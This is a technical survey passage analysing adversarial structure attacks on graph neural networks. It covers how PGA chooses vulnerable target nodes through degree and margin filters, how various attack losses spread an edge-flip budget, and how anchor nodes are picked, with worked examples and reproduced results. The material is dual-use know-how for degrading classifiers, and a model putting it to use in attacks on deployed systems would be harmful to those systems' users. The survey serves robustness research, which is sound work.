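Zhu and colleagues didn't test how similar a node's features are to its neighbours' features. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), which proposes a defence, treats low similarity as a sign of vulnerability alongside low degree. Its argument is that attacks work by connecting dissimilar nodes, and that a node that already fits poorly with its neighbours is easier to disrupt. Similarity may add little once the attacker knows the margin, since disagreement among a node's neighbours usually shrinks the margin. Testing similarity alongside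 the five properties above would be an easy way to check this.

### The three filters

PGA keeps an unlabelled node $v$ as a target if it passes three filters:

$$M_v > t_p \qquad d_v < t_d \qquad M_v < t_m$$

Here $d_v$ is the node's degree and $M_v$ is its margin, based on the predicted label. The margins come from a surrogate model, so the attacker doesn't need the victim model's parameters.

The preprocessing filter, $M_v > t_p$, is meant to remove nodes that the model already misclassifies. Changing a wrong prediction can't lower accuracy, and may raise it if the new label is correct. Because the true labels are hidden, PGA uses a very small margin as a sign that the prediction is probably wrong. The filter therefore mistakenly keeps nodes that the model misclassifies with high confidence and discards nodes that the model classifies correctly by a very small margin, which would be the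 easiest to flip.

The degree filter then removes well-connected nodes, and the margin filter keeps only nodes whose margin is between $t_p$ and $t_m$. The upper limit, $t_m$, removes nodes whose label the model predicts by a wide margin, since these are harder to flip. The lower limit, $t_p$, removes nodes that the model has probably misclassified already.

Zhu and colleagues set $t_d$ and $t_m$ to the same value, which they describe in their discussion of hyperparameters as a filtering ratio. A shared raw number would make no sense, because degrees are whole numbers and a gap between two probabilities is at most 1. A threshold of 5 would let every margin through, and a threshold of 0.5 would exclude every node that has an edge. With a ratio of 0.1, for example, a node passes if it is in the lowest 10% by degree and also in the lowest 10% by margin. The threshold is therefore a quantile,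 and the same ratio gives quite different cut-offs for degree and margin. The cut can't be exact for degree, because a sparse citation network has hundreds of nodes with one, two or three edges, so many nodes tie at the cut-off.

In tests on Cora and Citeseer, varying the ratio from 0.45 to 0.85 made little difference to the attack. If degree and margin were unrelated, these ratios would keep between 20% and 72% of the nodes, so even the strictest setting is fairly generous. A higher ratio keeps every target that a lower one would and adds only harder nodes, which the later steps of the attack can ignore. The filters therefore make a rough first selection, and much of the choosing happens in those later steps.

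### The filters on four nodes

The four nodes from the earlier example show which weak nodes rough cutoffs miss. Suppose the quantiles require a degree below 10 and a margin below 0.5, leaving aside the preprocessing filter for now.

| Node | Degree | Margin | Fake edges needed | Passes degree filter | Passes margin filter | Rank by $m(d+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
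| B | 2 | 0.9 | 3 | Yes | No | 3 |
| C | 20 | 0.3 | 7 | No | Yes | 4 |
| D | 20 | 0.04 | 1 | No | Yes | 1 |

Only A passes both filters. D needs just one fake edge, as A does, but the degree filter excludes it. Ranking the nodes by $m(d+1)$, which determines how many fake edges a node needs, puts D first, then A, B and C. An attacker with five edges who follows this ranking uses all of them to flip D, A and B. The filters leave A as the only target, so four of the five edges go unused.

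The filters fail here because they treat degree and margin separately. On a plot of degree against margin, they keep a rectangle, but nodes that need the same number of fake edges lie along a curve on which margin falls as degree rises. The rectangle cuts off both ends of that curve, excluding well-connected nodes with tiny margins and poorly connected nodes with large ones. It also includes a corner of fairly robust nodes. For example, a node with nine edges and a margin of 0.49 passes both filters and needs five fake edges, whereas B fails and needs three. The attacker could multiply degree by margin instead with no extra effort. On a real GCN, the product would only be an estimate because the effect of a fake edge varies with the anchor, but the filters ignore this variation too.

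How much losing D matters depends on the attacker's aim. If any changed prediction counts as a success, D is as good a target as A. But PGA's results are measured in accuracy, and by that measure D is worth much less. Suppose the margin is the gap between two class probabilities and these are accurate, so that a prediction with probability 0.52 is right 52% of the time. D's margin of 0.04 then means that its two classes have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. Flipping D's predicted label has a 0.52 chance of making a right prediction wrong and a 0.48 chance of making a wrong one right, so the attacker gains an average of only 0.04 misclassified nodes.

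The same holds for every node: the expected loss of accuracy from switching to the runner-up class equals the margin. Since the number of edges needed is about $m(d+1)$, the expected loss per edge is about

$$\frac{m}{m(d+1)} = \frac{1}{d+1}$$

The margin cancels out, so apart from rounding, each edge used on A or B removes a third of a correct prediction, and each edge used on C or D removes about a twentieth. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy without knowing the labels should therefore choose targets by degree alone. This makes it right for PGA to drop D, which the preprocessing filter would probably drop anyway. By the same reasoning, dropping B is a mistake, because using three edges on B lowers accuracy as much as using one edge on each of three nodes like A.

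This calculation makes the same simplifications as the example, and a GCN's probabilities aren't fully accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that the model was overconfident about the nodes easiest to flip, which would make flipping them worth even less. Still, the calculation suggests that the degree filter should matter more than the margin filter, and Zhu and colleagues' experiments allow a rough check of this.

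### How much each filter contributes

Zhu and colleagues ran PGA with some of its filters removed, and also with random targets. The budget was 5% of edges in each case. These are the GCN's accuracies after the attack, in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Targets | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.02 | 71.46 | 82.94 | 79.18 |
| Random | 69.98 | 63.36 | 67.44 | 44.56 |
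| Margin filter only | 67.62 | 63.42 | 63.94 | 33.02 |
| Degree filter only | 68.26 | 61.60 | 63.80 | 30.66 |
| No preprocessing filter | 68.84 | 62.28 | 64.16 | 31.02 |
| All three filters | 66.26 | 61.12 | 62.62 | 29.98 |

Using the full set of filters gives the lowest accuracy in every network, but the advantage over random targets varies widely. The additional drop in accuracy is 14.6 points in Pubmed, 4.8 in Cora-ML, 3.7 in Cora and 2.2 in Citeseer. Attacking random targets already lowers the GCN's accuracy by 12 points in Cora, about three quarters of the drop that PGA causes there. When most nodes in a network are easy to flip, a random selection will include many of them.

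The degree filter alone achieves 95% of the improvement over random targets in Pubmed, and a little under 80% in Citeseer and Cora-ML. In Citeseer, the margin filter alone does no better than random targets against the GCN, and does worse against three of the other four victim models. This fits the calculation above. The GCN misclassifies 29% of Citeseer's nodes before any attack, and many of those nodes probably have small margins, so an attacker who favours small margins will often change labels that were already wrong. The exception is Cora, where the margin filter did slightly better than the degree filter, although the difference of 0.64 points is smaller than the variation between runs.

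Zhu and colleagues conclude that every filter is necessary. The results support this for Cora, where removing any one filter weakens the attack by 1.4 to 2.6 points. The support is weaker for Pubmed. With GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples a node's neighbours instead of using all of them, accuracy there was 47.68% with all three filters and 47.80% with the degree filter alone, and the standard deviations were around 2 points. Using all three filters gave the strongest attack on all five victim models in all four networks, but these twenty results aren't independent, because the same kind of surrogate chose the edges in all of them.

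They also tested the reverse policy on Cora by attacking nodes that looked robust. The GCN's accuracy fell only to 75.48%, compared with 69.98% for random targets and 66.26% for weak ones. Comparing weak targets with robust ones therefore overstates how much the filters help an attacker who would otherwise choose at random.

This comparison lists GraphSAGE's accuracy after the attack on weak nodes as 67.50%, with a standard deviation of 0.21, which is almost certainly a copying error. The column beside it has the same figures for SGC, a GCN without the ReLU, and the main results and the filter experiment both list 71.42% for GraphSAGE. With 71.42%, GraphSAGE's drop in accuracy from the attack on weak nodes is 10.1 points instead of 14.0, still far more than the 1.6 points for robust nodes.

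### How weak the selected nodes are

Accuracy after an attack depends on the choice of both edges and targets. To test the choice of targets separately, Zhu and colleagues attacked each selected node with SGA, the targeted attack they had used to show that most nodes can be successfully attacked with only a few fake edges. The table shows how many of the selected nodes were successfully attacked with one or two fake edges.

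| Network | Nodes selected | One edge | Two edges | More than two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 276 | 229 | 47 | 0 |
| Citeseer | 245 | 199 | 46 | 0 |
| Cora-ML | 314 | 269 | 44 | 1 |
| Pubmed | 692 | 511 | 107 | 74 |

At most two edges were enough to flip every target in Cora and Citeseer, and 618 of the 692 in Pubmed. The filters clearly avoid robust nodes, but it is harder to tell how much better they do than chance, because the table has no matching count for randomly chosen nodes. One edge was enough for 83% of the selected nodes in Cora and 81% in Citeseer, close to the shares of all nodes that one added edge flipped in the exhaustive search described earlier. This makes "276 out of 276" less remarkable than it sounds, although the comparison is rough. Trying every edge on the victim finds attacks that SGA would miss, so SGA would probably have flipped fewer of the unselected nodes.

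The counts also help explain why the Pubmed results differ so much from the others. PGA lowered the GCN's accuracy on Pubmed by 49 points. The 692 targets must have come mostly or entirely from the test nodes. The usual test set has 1,000 nodes, so if the targets had come from all 19,717 nodes, only about 35 would have been in it, far too few for such a drop. The budget, however, was 5% of all the edges in the graph, or 2,216 flips. That is more than three flips per target, and about 725 would have been enough for the 618 nodes that needed one or two edges each.

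Cora is a better test of whether choosing targets makes a small budget more effective. The attacker had 263 edge flips for 276 targets. If each flip affected only one target, that was enough to change the predictions for the 229 nodes that needed one flip and 17 of those that needed two, a total of 246. Accuracy fell by 15.8 points, which on a test set of 1,000 nodes is a net loss of about 158 correct predictions, 88 fewer than 246. Some of those 88 were probably nodes that the GCN had already misclassified, so changing their predictions didn't lower accuracy. In other cases, the edges chosen on the surrogate may have failed on the victim, or PGA may have used several edges when one was enough.

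Zhu and colleagues based their criticism of earlier global attacks on another measure, the hit rate. This is the number of added edges that connect directly to the weakest nodes, those that a single fake neighbour can flip, divided by the budget. A low hit rate suggests that an attack is placing its edges elsewhere, but a high one doesn't guarantee an efficient attack, because the measure also counts edges to a node that has already flipped. In the four-node example, putting all five edges on A has a hit rate of 100% and flips one node, while the plan that flips A, B and D has a hit rate of 40%.

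### Choosing targets again during the attack

PGA chooses its targets at the start and keeps the same list until the budget runs out, although it recomputes the gradients as the graph changes. A node that has already flipped stays on the list, and only the attack loss can prevent further edge changes around it. A node that was too robust at the start can't be added later, even if changes to its neighbours have weakened it.

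An alternative is to rank the nodes again between rounds. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, did this in an attack called SeqGIA. It is an injection attack, which leaves the existing edges alone and connects newly created nodes to the graph. SeqGIA gives each possible target a vulnerability score:

$$s_v = (1-p_v)\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{b\,d_v}}+\frac{0.1}{d_v}\right)$$

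In this formula, $p_v$ is the model's probability for the label it originally predicted, $d_v$ is the node's degree, and $b$ is the largest number of edges an injected node may have. The score is high for nodes with few edges and uncertain predictions, and it drops to zero as soon as the prediction changes. In each round, SeqGIA does the following:

1. Score all the possible targets on the current graph and select the highest-scoring ones.
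2. Create a batch of new nodes, and optimise their features and their connections to the selected targets.
3. Add the batch to the graph permanently, and start again unless all the nodes have been used.

By default, each round uses at most a fifth of the new nodes and selects as many targets as it has edges to add, if enough targets are available. On Arxiv, a citation network with 169,343 papers, the attacker could inject 1,500 nodes with up to 100 edges each. That makes five rounds, each with 300 new nodes and up to 30,000 edges.

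Unlike PGA's filters, the score lets one sign make up for the other. With $b = 20$ and each margin read as a gap between two probabilities, the four nodes score 0.067 (A), 0.024 (D), 0.018 (C) and 0.010 (B). D now ranks second instead of being excluded. But C ranks above B, even though C needs seven fake edges and B only three. This happens because $1-p_v$ is close to zero for a confident prediction, however few neighbours support it.

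Ranking again can correct such a mistake, provided that B gets an edge at some point. After one fake edge, B's margin is 0.425 and its score rises to 0.043, well above C's. If the attacker simply reran PGA's degree filter, B would look harder to flip because the fake edge raises its degree from 2 to 3, even though B is now one edge closer to flipping. The product $m(d+1)$ measures this progress better, since in the example it falls by exactly 1 with each fake edge, from 2.7 to 1.7 to 0.7.

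That regularity also means that the attacker in the example would learn nothing new by ranking again, since the number of edges still needed is the original number minus those already added. Ranking again can help only when a flip has effects that the first ranking didn't predict, such as weakening a second node nearby. The interactions between edges that Akhondzadeh and colleagues found show that real graphs have such effects, but how much an attacker gains by responding to them is still uncertain. Chen, Yang and colleagues introduced the rounds mainly to save computation on large graphs, and their comparison of attacks doesn't separate the benefit of new targets from that of the method's other parts. A direct test would be to run PGA twice with the same budget, once with a fixed list of targets and once with new targets chosen after, say, every fifty flips.

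### Earlier attacks that used differences between nodes

At least two attacks took differences in node robustness into account before PGA, so Zhu and colleagues' description of PGA as the first to do so is wrong as a general claim. The injection attack from *TDGIA* (2021) scores each node's "topological vulnerability" and connects the injected nodes to the highest scorers. SeqGIA, published the year before PGA, adapted that score to rank its targets. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) describes attacks based on node degree as extensively studied.

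*Cluster Attack* is given its targets in advance and groups those with similar vulnerability, so that one fake node can affect several of them together. Its success rate on Cora was 72%, compared with 62% when vulnerability values were assigned at random. A year earlier, *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) had defined, for each node, which sets of altered nodes would cause it to be misclassified. It used this analysis to choose which nodes' features to alter, and the altered nodes need not be the ones that are misclassified.

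Two papers from the months before PGA also address how a global attack divides its budget. Wang, Pang and Dong used the certificate-based weights described earlier, and *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) changed the loss to stop low-confidence nodes from using up the budget.

Zhu and colleagues also make the narrower claim that PGA is the first global attack to target vulnerable nodes instead of all nodes. This claim is easier to defend if it covers only attacks that flip edges between existing nodes. The injection attacks add nodes, and the two methods from 2023 keep every node in the loss and adjust its influence. Unlike these methods, PGA uses its filters to exclude most of the graph from consideration before the attack begins.

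## Can the attack loss find the vulnerable nodes by itself?

Instead of using a target list, an attacker can also keep every node in the attack loss and use the gradient to place edges on the vulnerable ones. How well this works depends on the shape of the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, many edges go to nodes whose predictions have already flipped. Since 2021, several papers have proposed losses that avoid this.

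### How a loss distributes the budget

A gradient-based global attack adds up the loss $L_v$ of every attacked node $v$ and computes the derivative of the total with respect to each possible edge flip $e$. By the chain rule, node $v$ contributes

$$\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial z_v}\cdot\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial A_e}$$

where $z_v$ stands for the node's class scores. The left-hand term is the slope of the loss at the node's current scores, and the right-hand term is the effect of the edge on those scores.

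The effect of an added edge already depends on the node's degree. In the averaging model used for nodes A to D, a fake neighbour initially lowers a node's score at a rate of $(1+m)/(d+1)$. This is 0.43 for A, which has two neighbours, and 0.06 for C, which has twenty, although both have a margin of 0.3. The attacker therefore doesn't need to include degree in the loss, and only has to choose how steep the loss is at each margin.

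### Why cross-entropy wastes edges

The cross-entropy of a node is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the node's original class (the true class if the attacker knows it, otherwise the class predicted on the clean graph). The slope of $-\log p$ has size $1/p$, which is 2.5 at a probability of 0.4 and 10 at 0.1. In a network with seven classes, a node at 0.1 must have flipped already, because some other class has a probability of at least 0.15. Yet its gradient gets four times as much weight as the gradient of a node at 0.4.

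*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* illustrates the problem with two joined nodes. Removing the edge between them lowers one node's probability for the correct class from 0.7 to 0.2, which flips its prediction, and leaves the other node at 0.6. The attacker should now work on the node at 0.6, but cross-entropy gives the flipped node three times the weight. Further edge changes then lower the flipped node's probability even more, which increases its weight again.

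The factor $1/p$ overstates the problem somewhat, because a probability near 0 hardly moves when the class scores change. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) measures a node's influence by summing the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to its class scores. For cross-entropy the sum is $2(1-p)$, so a node with $p = 0.1$ has only 1.5 times the influence of one with $p = 0.4$. But influence still grows as $p$ falls, and a node with $p = 0.1$ has more than twice the influence of one with $p = 0.6$ that could still be flipped.

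Experiments also show this waste. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, attacked single-layer GCNs with a budget of 1% of edges. In some runs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its original level while the cross-entropy kept rising. The attack was undoing earlier misclassifications to make other predictions more wrong.

The choice of loss also matters in an attack that uses no gradients, so gradients aren't the only cause. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate sets of edge flips, recombines and randomly alters them, and retains the best. On Cora-ML with a 5% budget, a basic version of the search left the GCN with 78.9% accuracy when it ranked candidates by cross-entropy, and 54.0% when it ranked them by accuracy.

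### GraD's correction

GraD, the attack from the gradient-debias paper, multiplies each node's cross-entropy by its current $p$, which it treats as a constant when taking the derivative. This cancels the factor $1/p$, so the attack lowers the sum of the probabilities $p$. By Peng and Xu's measure, a node's influence is then $2p(1-p)$. This peaks at $p = 0.5$ and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so firmly misclassified nodes and those classified correctly with high confidence have little influence.

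The paper compared GraD as a poisoning attack with Meta-Self, an earlier attack that uses cross-entropy on the predicted labels. Peng and Xu later reran both. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a GCN trained on the altered graph, with an attack budget of 5% of edges.

| Network | Meta-Self, original | GraD, original | Meta-Self, 2026 rerun | GraD, 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.8 | 71.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 |
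| Citeseer | 60.4 | 55.8 | 68.3 | 60.5 |
| Cora-ML | 76.2 | 75.0 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Polblogs | 75.8 | 69.5 | 77.6 | 74.4 |

GraD was stronger in every comparison. In the original tests on Cora, GraD lowered accuracy by 10.3 points from 81.7% without an attack, while Meta-Self lowered it by 5.9. GraD's advantage on Cora-ML was only about one point both times. The confidence distributions fit the explanation, because Meta-Self left many nodes with probabilities near 0 or 1 and GraD left fewer.

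### Small margins and low confidence

The advice in GraD to stop attacking low-confidence nodes is compatible with the preference in PGA for nodes with small margins, because a node with low confidence in its original class can be on either side of the decision boundary. The sign of the margin shows which side: it is positive while the node keeps its original class and negative after it flips. Suppose a node has probability 0.40 for its original class and 0.35 for the runner-up. Its margin is 0.05, and a small perturbation will flip it. If the original class has probability 0.10 and another class has 0.80, the margin is −0.70. That node has already flipped, so the attacker gains nothing by attacking it further.

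The probability $p$ alone can't always show whether a node has kept its label. With seven classes, a node with $p = 0.40$ keeps its label if the next most likely class has 0.35, but has lost it if another class has 0.55. GraD's loss treats these two cases the same or nearly the same, whereas a margin-based loss can distinguish them.

### Masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin

Geisler and colleagues set two conditions for a good global attack loss. Its slope should be zero for misclassified nodes, and for correctly classified nodes it should be steeper the closer they are to the decision boundary. Cross-entropy violates the first condition. The Carlini-Wagner loss, another common choice, satisfies it by using the margin until the node flips and then staying constant. But its slope is the same for all correctly classified nodes, so in the worst case the attack uses the whole budget on confident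 nodes without flipping any.

Masked cross-entropy averages $-\log p$ over only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly. This meets both conditions when there are two classes. The tanh margin instead applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, to the gap between raw class scores:

$$L_v = \tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y} z_{v,c} - z_{v,y}\Big)$$

This loss is steepest at the decision boundary and flattens on both sides, but never completely, so a node that has just flipped still has some influence.

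The following values are Peng and Xu's measure of influence, calculated for a node with two classes and leaving out the averaging over nodes.

| Loss | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.4$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| GraD | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Tanh margin | 0.10 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.10 |

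GraD's loss is closely related to the tanh margin. With two classes, $p$ equals $\tfrac12(1+\tanh(g/2))$, where $g$ is the gap between the raw scores, so GraD's loss is a tanh margin with half the steepness.

Geisler and colleagues compared the losses in two kinds of attack. One flips edges greedily and permanently, while the other uses PGD, which adjusts a weight between 0 and 1 for every candidate edge and decides on actual flips at the end. Against a GCN on Cora-ML with an original accuracy of 82.7% and a budget of 10%, the accuracies after the attack were:

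| Loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| Tanh margin | 65.3 | 66.2 |

Masked cross-entropy doubled the damage of the greedy attack, from 9.1 points to 18.6, but did not improve PGD. Geisler and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to how PGD stays within the budget. After each gradient step, it subtracts the same amount from the weights of all candidate edges. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy no longer gives its edges any gradient, but they keep losing weight. The node eventually returns to its original class, its edges receive gradient again, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin prevents this by pushing nodes a safe distance past the decision boundary.

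This ranking doesn't always hold. Against three GNNs with built-in defences, PGD did slightly more damage on Cora-ML at this budget with cross-entropy than with the tanh margin. The differences between losses also shrink as the budget grows. Geisler and colleagues suspect that with a very large budget it makes sense to attack the confident nodes first, since these are the hardest to flip. Even so, the tanh margin became a common choice for global attacks, and *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) uses it for node classification.

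A proof also shows that any loss that meets both conditions flips the largest possible number of nodes if the attacker works through them in the order of the loss's slope. The proof assumes that the attacked nodes don't influence each other and that the number of edges needed to flip a node depends only on its margin. Nodes A and C break the margin assumption because they have equal margins but need one and seven edges, respectively. The assumption may still be good enough for a small budget, because in a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML, each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins needed exactly one edge.

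### Two nodes and two edges

The proof also assumes that the attacker finishes one node before starting the next. A greedy attack doesn't do this, because it chooses the edge that looks best after each change to the graph. Suppose two nodes in the averaging model each have two neighbours and a score of 0.6, and the attacker has a budget of two edges. One fake neighbour lowers a node's score to $(1.8-1)/4 = 0.2$, and a second lowers it to $(1.8-2)/5 = -0.04$, which flips the node's label. The attacker can therefore flip one label by putting both edges on the same node, but splitting them between the nodes flips neither.

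A greedy attacker compares how much each edge would lower the quantity it is minimising:

| Quantity to lower | First edge on a node | Second edge on the same node | Result with two edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.24 | One edge each, no flips |
| tanh(score) | 0.34 | 0.24 | One edge each, no flips |
| tanh(5 × score) | 0.23 | 0.96 | Both edges on one node, one flip |

Each additional fake neighbour lowers a node's score by less, because the average already includes the earlier ones. An untouched node therefore looks like a better target than one already under attack, unless the loss is steep enough near the boundary to compensate. Plain tanh is not steep enough, because it is almost a straight line between −0.6 and 0.6. Multiplying the score by 5 puts most of the drop in the loss close to zero, and a factor of about 2 would be enough to change the result.

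Masked cross-entropy meets both of Geisler and colleagues' conditions but fails here too, because it favours nodes close to the boundary too weakly. If the score is the gap between two class probabilities, the gradient for a new fake edge is 0.33 at the untouched node and 0.25 at the node that already has one.

A real GCN's raw scores usually cover a wider range than those in the example. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the raw scores, where tanh is nearly flat. The tanh margin can therefore concentrate edges without an extra multiplier, but how strongly depends on the scale of the model's scores. The same attack could choose different nodes for two models that predict the same labels with different confidence.

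A steeper loss has its own weakness, as nodes A to D show. With five edges, the best plan flips A with one edge, D with one and B with three. Greedy descent on the raw scores puts three edges on B and two on A, wasting one on A after it has flipped. Greedy descent on tanh(5 × score) puts two on A and three on D, wasting three. Either way, only two labels change. Greedy descent on the steep loss never attacks B because B's margin of 0.9 lies on the flat part of the curve, where the first edge barely changes the loss.

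An attack that compares complete sets of five edges by the number of labels they flip can find the best plan. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' evolutionary search compares candidates this way when it ranks them by accuracy. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. Much of the improvement probably came from the search rather than the objective, because a margin-based loss did nearly as well as accuracy in the same search, and the strongest gradient-based competitor already used the tanh margin. When there is only one target, accuracy can't guide the search because it stays the same until the label flips, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the tanh margin instead.

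### Weighting nodes by their certificates

The losses above infer how weak a node is from its current scores. Wang, Pang and Dong instead add an explicit weight to each node's loss, based on its certified perturbation size $K$, the number of flips that a smoothed version of the model provably withstands:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\exp(aK)}$$

With the default $a = 1$, the weight is 0.50 for a node with $K = 0$, 0.27 for $K = 1$ and 0.05 for $K = 3$. The attack then runs as usual on the weighted loss. To update the weights as the graph changes, it recomputes the certificates every 10 iterations for evasion (100 in total) and every 2 iterations for poisoning (10 in total).

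Wang, Pang and Dong considered sorting the nodes by $K$ and attacking them one at a time. They rejected this because it would require a separate optimisation for every node, and because each edge can affect the predictions of many nodes. With weights, the loss counts an edge's effect on every node it weakens.

The paper compares its weights with simpler ones on Cora, using PGD with the Carlini-Wagner and cross-entropy losses and a large budget of 20% of edges. It defines its measure as the share of misclassified nodes but describes the attacks with the highest values as the weakest, so the numbers must be the accuracy after the attack.

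| Node weights | PGD with Carlini-Wagner | PGD with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Degree | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Certificate | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Certificate weights gave the strongest attack in both columns, and random weights did worse than no weights. The comparison with degree weights isn't quite fair, because they use the same formula with the degree in place of $K$, which reduces the weight of a node with ten edges to 0.00005 and practically removes it from the loss. A smaller value of $a$ might have suited degree better. The gradient also already depends on degree, so these weights count it twice.

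A more basic problem with the certificates is that 200 samples are too few to certify even one flip at the reported noise level. By the stated formulas, every node would then have $K = 0$ and a weight of 0.50, and the weighted attack would choose the same edges as the unweighted one. Yet the paper reports a range of certified sizes, so the experiments must have differed from the description. The gain may be real, but it is unclear what the weights measured.

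The experiment also doesn't show whether certificates add anything to a better loss. Both base losses in the table have the flaws that Geisler and colleagues had described two years earlier. The table doesn't include the tanh margin, which would be the natural baseline because it needs no extra runs of the model.

### Newer losses for poisoning attacks

In a poisoning attack, the attack loss doesn't fully determine which edges the attack changes. Attacks such as Meta-Self and GraD compute a meta-gradient, which includes an edge's effect on the surrogate's training as well as on its predictions. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In et al., 2024) counted the edge flips on Citeseer, where 10% of the nodes had labels for training. GraD made about 182 flips, and on average less than one of them was between two unlabelled nodes. About two thirds of the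 flips made by a PGD attack without meta-gradients were between two unlabelled nodes.

Yoon and colleagues explain that the surrogate trains only on labelled nodes, so edges near those nodes have extra influence through training. When they kept the surrogate's weights fixed, more flips joined unlabelled nodes. Their attack, Metacon, keeps the meta-gradient but adds a contrastive loss that brings unlabelled nodes into the surrogate's training.

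It is less clear that this bias needs correcting. In Peng and Xu's rerun, the better of two Metacon versions reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 76.8%, while GraD reduced it to 69.5%. GraD was also stronger on Citeseer, but Metacon was slightly stronger on Polblogs and Cora-ML. Labelled nodes affect what the victim model learns about every other node, so adding edges around them may be a good use of a poisoning budget even if they are robust.

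Peng and Xu's own attack, MetaDist, changes the loss again. A "teacher" model, trained on the clean graph, gives each node a probability $t_c$ for every class $c$. A "student" model trained on the altered graph gives its own probabilities $s_c$, and the attack maximises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

$$\sum_c s_c\log\frac{s_c}{t_c}$$

Like GraD's loss, MetaDist's loss gives little influence to nodes whose predictions are confident, whether right or wrong. But a node's influence peaks after it has crossed the decision boundary. If there are two classes and the teacher gives a node's original class a probability of 0.95, the node's influence is 1.2 when the student gives that class a probability of 0.6, 1.6 at 0.4 and 0.9 at 0.1. MetaDist therefore keeps pushing nodes for some time after their predictions flip. In Peng and Xu's tests, most nodes misclassified after a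 MetaDist attack had a confidence close to 1 in the wrong class, while GraD's were mostly between 0.4 and 0.7.

How far a loss should push a node past the boundary depends on whether the attack comes before or after training. An evasion attack comes after training, so pushing a node further than the flip requires would be a waste. In a poisoning attack, the extra push helps the flip survive retraining. Zhang and colleagues also had trouble with flips not surviving retraining when they used MiBTack.

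MetaDist was the strongest attack in all of Peng and Xu's comparisons and reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 67.2%. Accuracy rose to 75.0% when they replaced its divergence with the ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence, which, like cross-entropy, concentrates on nodes that are already misclassified. But MetaDist also updates the teacher during the attack. With a fixed teacher, it beat GraD by 1.1 points on Cora, 2.0 on Polblogs and 3.6 on Cora-ML, and lost by 1.0 on Citeseer. The new loss alone is therefore at most a modest improvement over GraD's.

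Peng and Xu also credit its larger gradients, which were more than ten times the size of GraD's. This explanation is doubtful. The attack flips the edge with the largest gradient, so only the relative influence of different nodes can matter, and multiplying every gradient by ten doesn't change that.

### Filters or weights?

A filter such as PGA's in effect gives each node a weight of 1 or 0, fixed before the attack. A well-shaped loss can reweight nodes as they weaken or flip, and it can keep a node like D that a degree filter removes. It can still miss a node like B, whose gradient is too small at the start to attract any edges, but PGA's margin filter misses B as well.

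Zhu and colleagues' filter experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because it compares filtered targets with random ones and doesn't include a run with all nodes in the loss. A better loss could produce some or all of the improvement over random targets without filtering. Running one attack with the tanh margin, with and without the filters, would answer the question.

The closest existing test comes from Akhondzadeh and colleagues, whose search can apply a hard rule of its own. When it replaces an edge at random, at least one end of the new edge must be an attacked node that hasn't flipped yet. These are the GCN's accuracies on Cora-ML with and without this rule:

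| Objective | Budget | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5% | 78.9 | 72.5 |
| Accuracy | 5% | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 10% | 76.9 | 68.8 |
| Accuracy | 10% | 48.3 | 42.0 |

Changing the objective had a much larger effect than adding the rule. With accuracy as the objective, the rule gained only 1 point at a 5% budget but 6 points at 10%, when more nodes had flipped and a random edge was more likely to land on one of them. Unlike PGA's list, the rule drops nodes only as they flip, so it never excludes a node for looking too robust at the start. An attacker combining the two approaches would probably do best with a loss that focuses on the boundary and a target list that changes during the attack.

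## Which nodes should the changed edges connect to?

Choosing a target fixes only one end of a changed edge. Whether the change helps the attacker also depends on the anchor node at the other end. For example, adding an edge between the target and a node of the same class usually makes the target's predicted label harder to change.

Pubmed's 19,717 nodes form 194,370,186 pairs, and an attacker could flip any of them. According to Zhu and colleagues, a global attack that stores every pair needs about 20 GB of memory. PGA first selected 692 targets, which reduced the candidates to the roughly 13.4 million pairs that include at least one target, or 7% of the total. That is still about 6,000 times the budget of 2,216 flips, so PGA also narrows down the anchors.

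### PGA's shared pool of anchors

To find edges to add, PGA does the following:

1. For each target, find the class that the surrogate considers second most likely, and collect all nodes that the surrogate assigns to that class.
2. Pool these nodes over all targets.
3. Pair every node in the pool with every target, and compute the gradient of the attack loss once for all pairs.
4. Keep the $k$ pairs with the largest gradients, and drop every anchor that appears in none of them.
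5. Pair the remaining anchors with every target again. These pairs are the edges that the attack may add.

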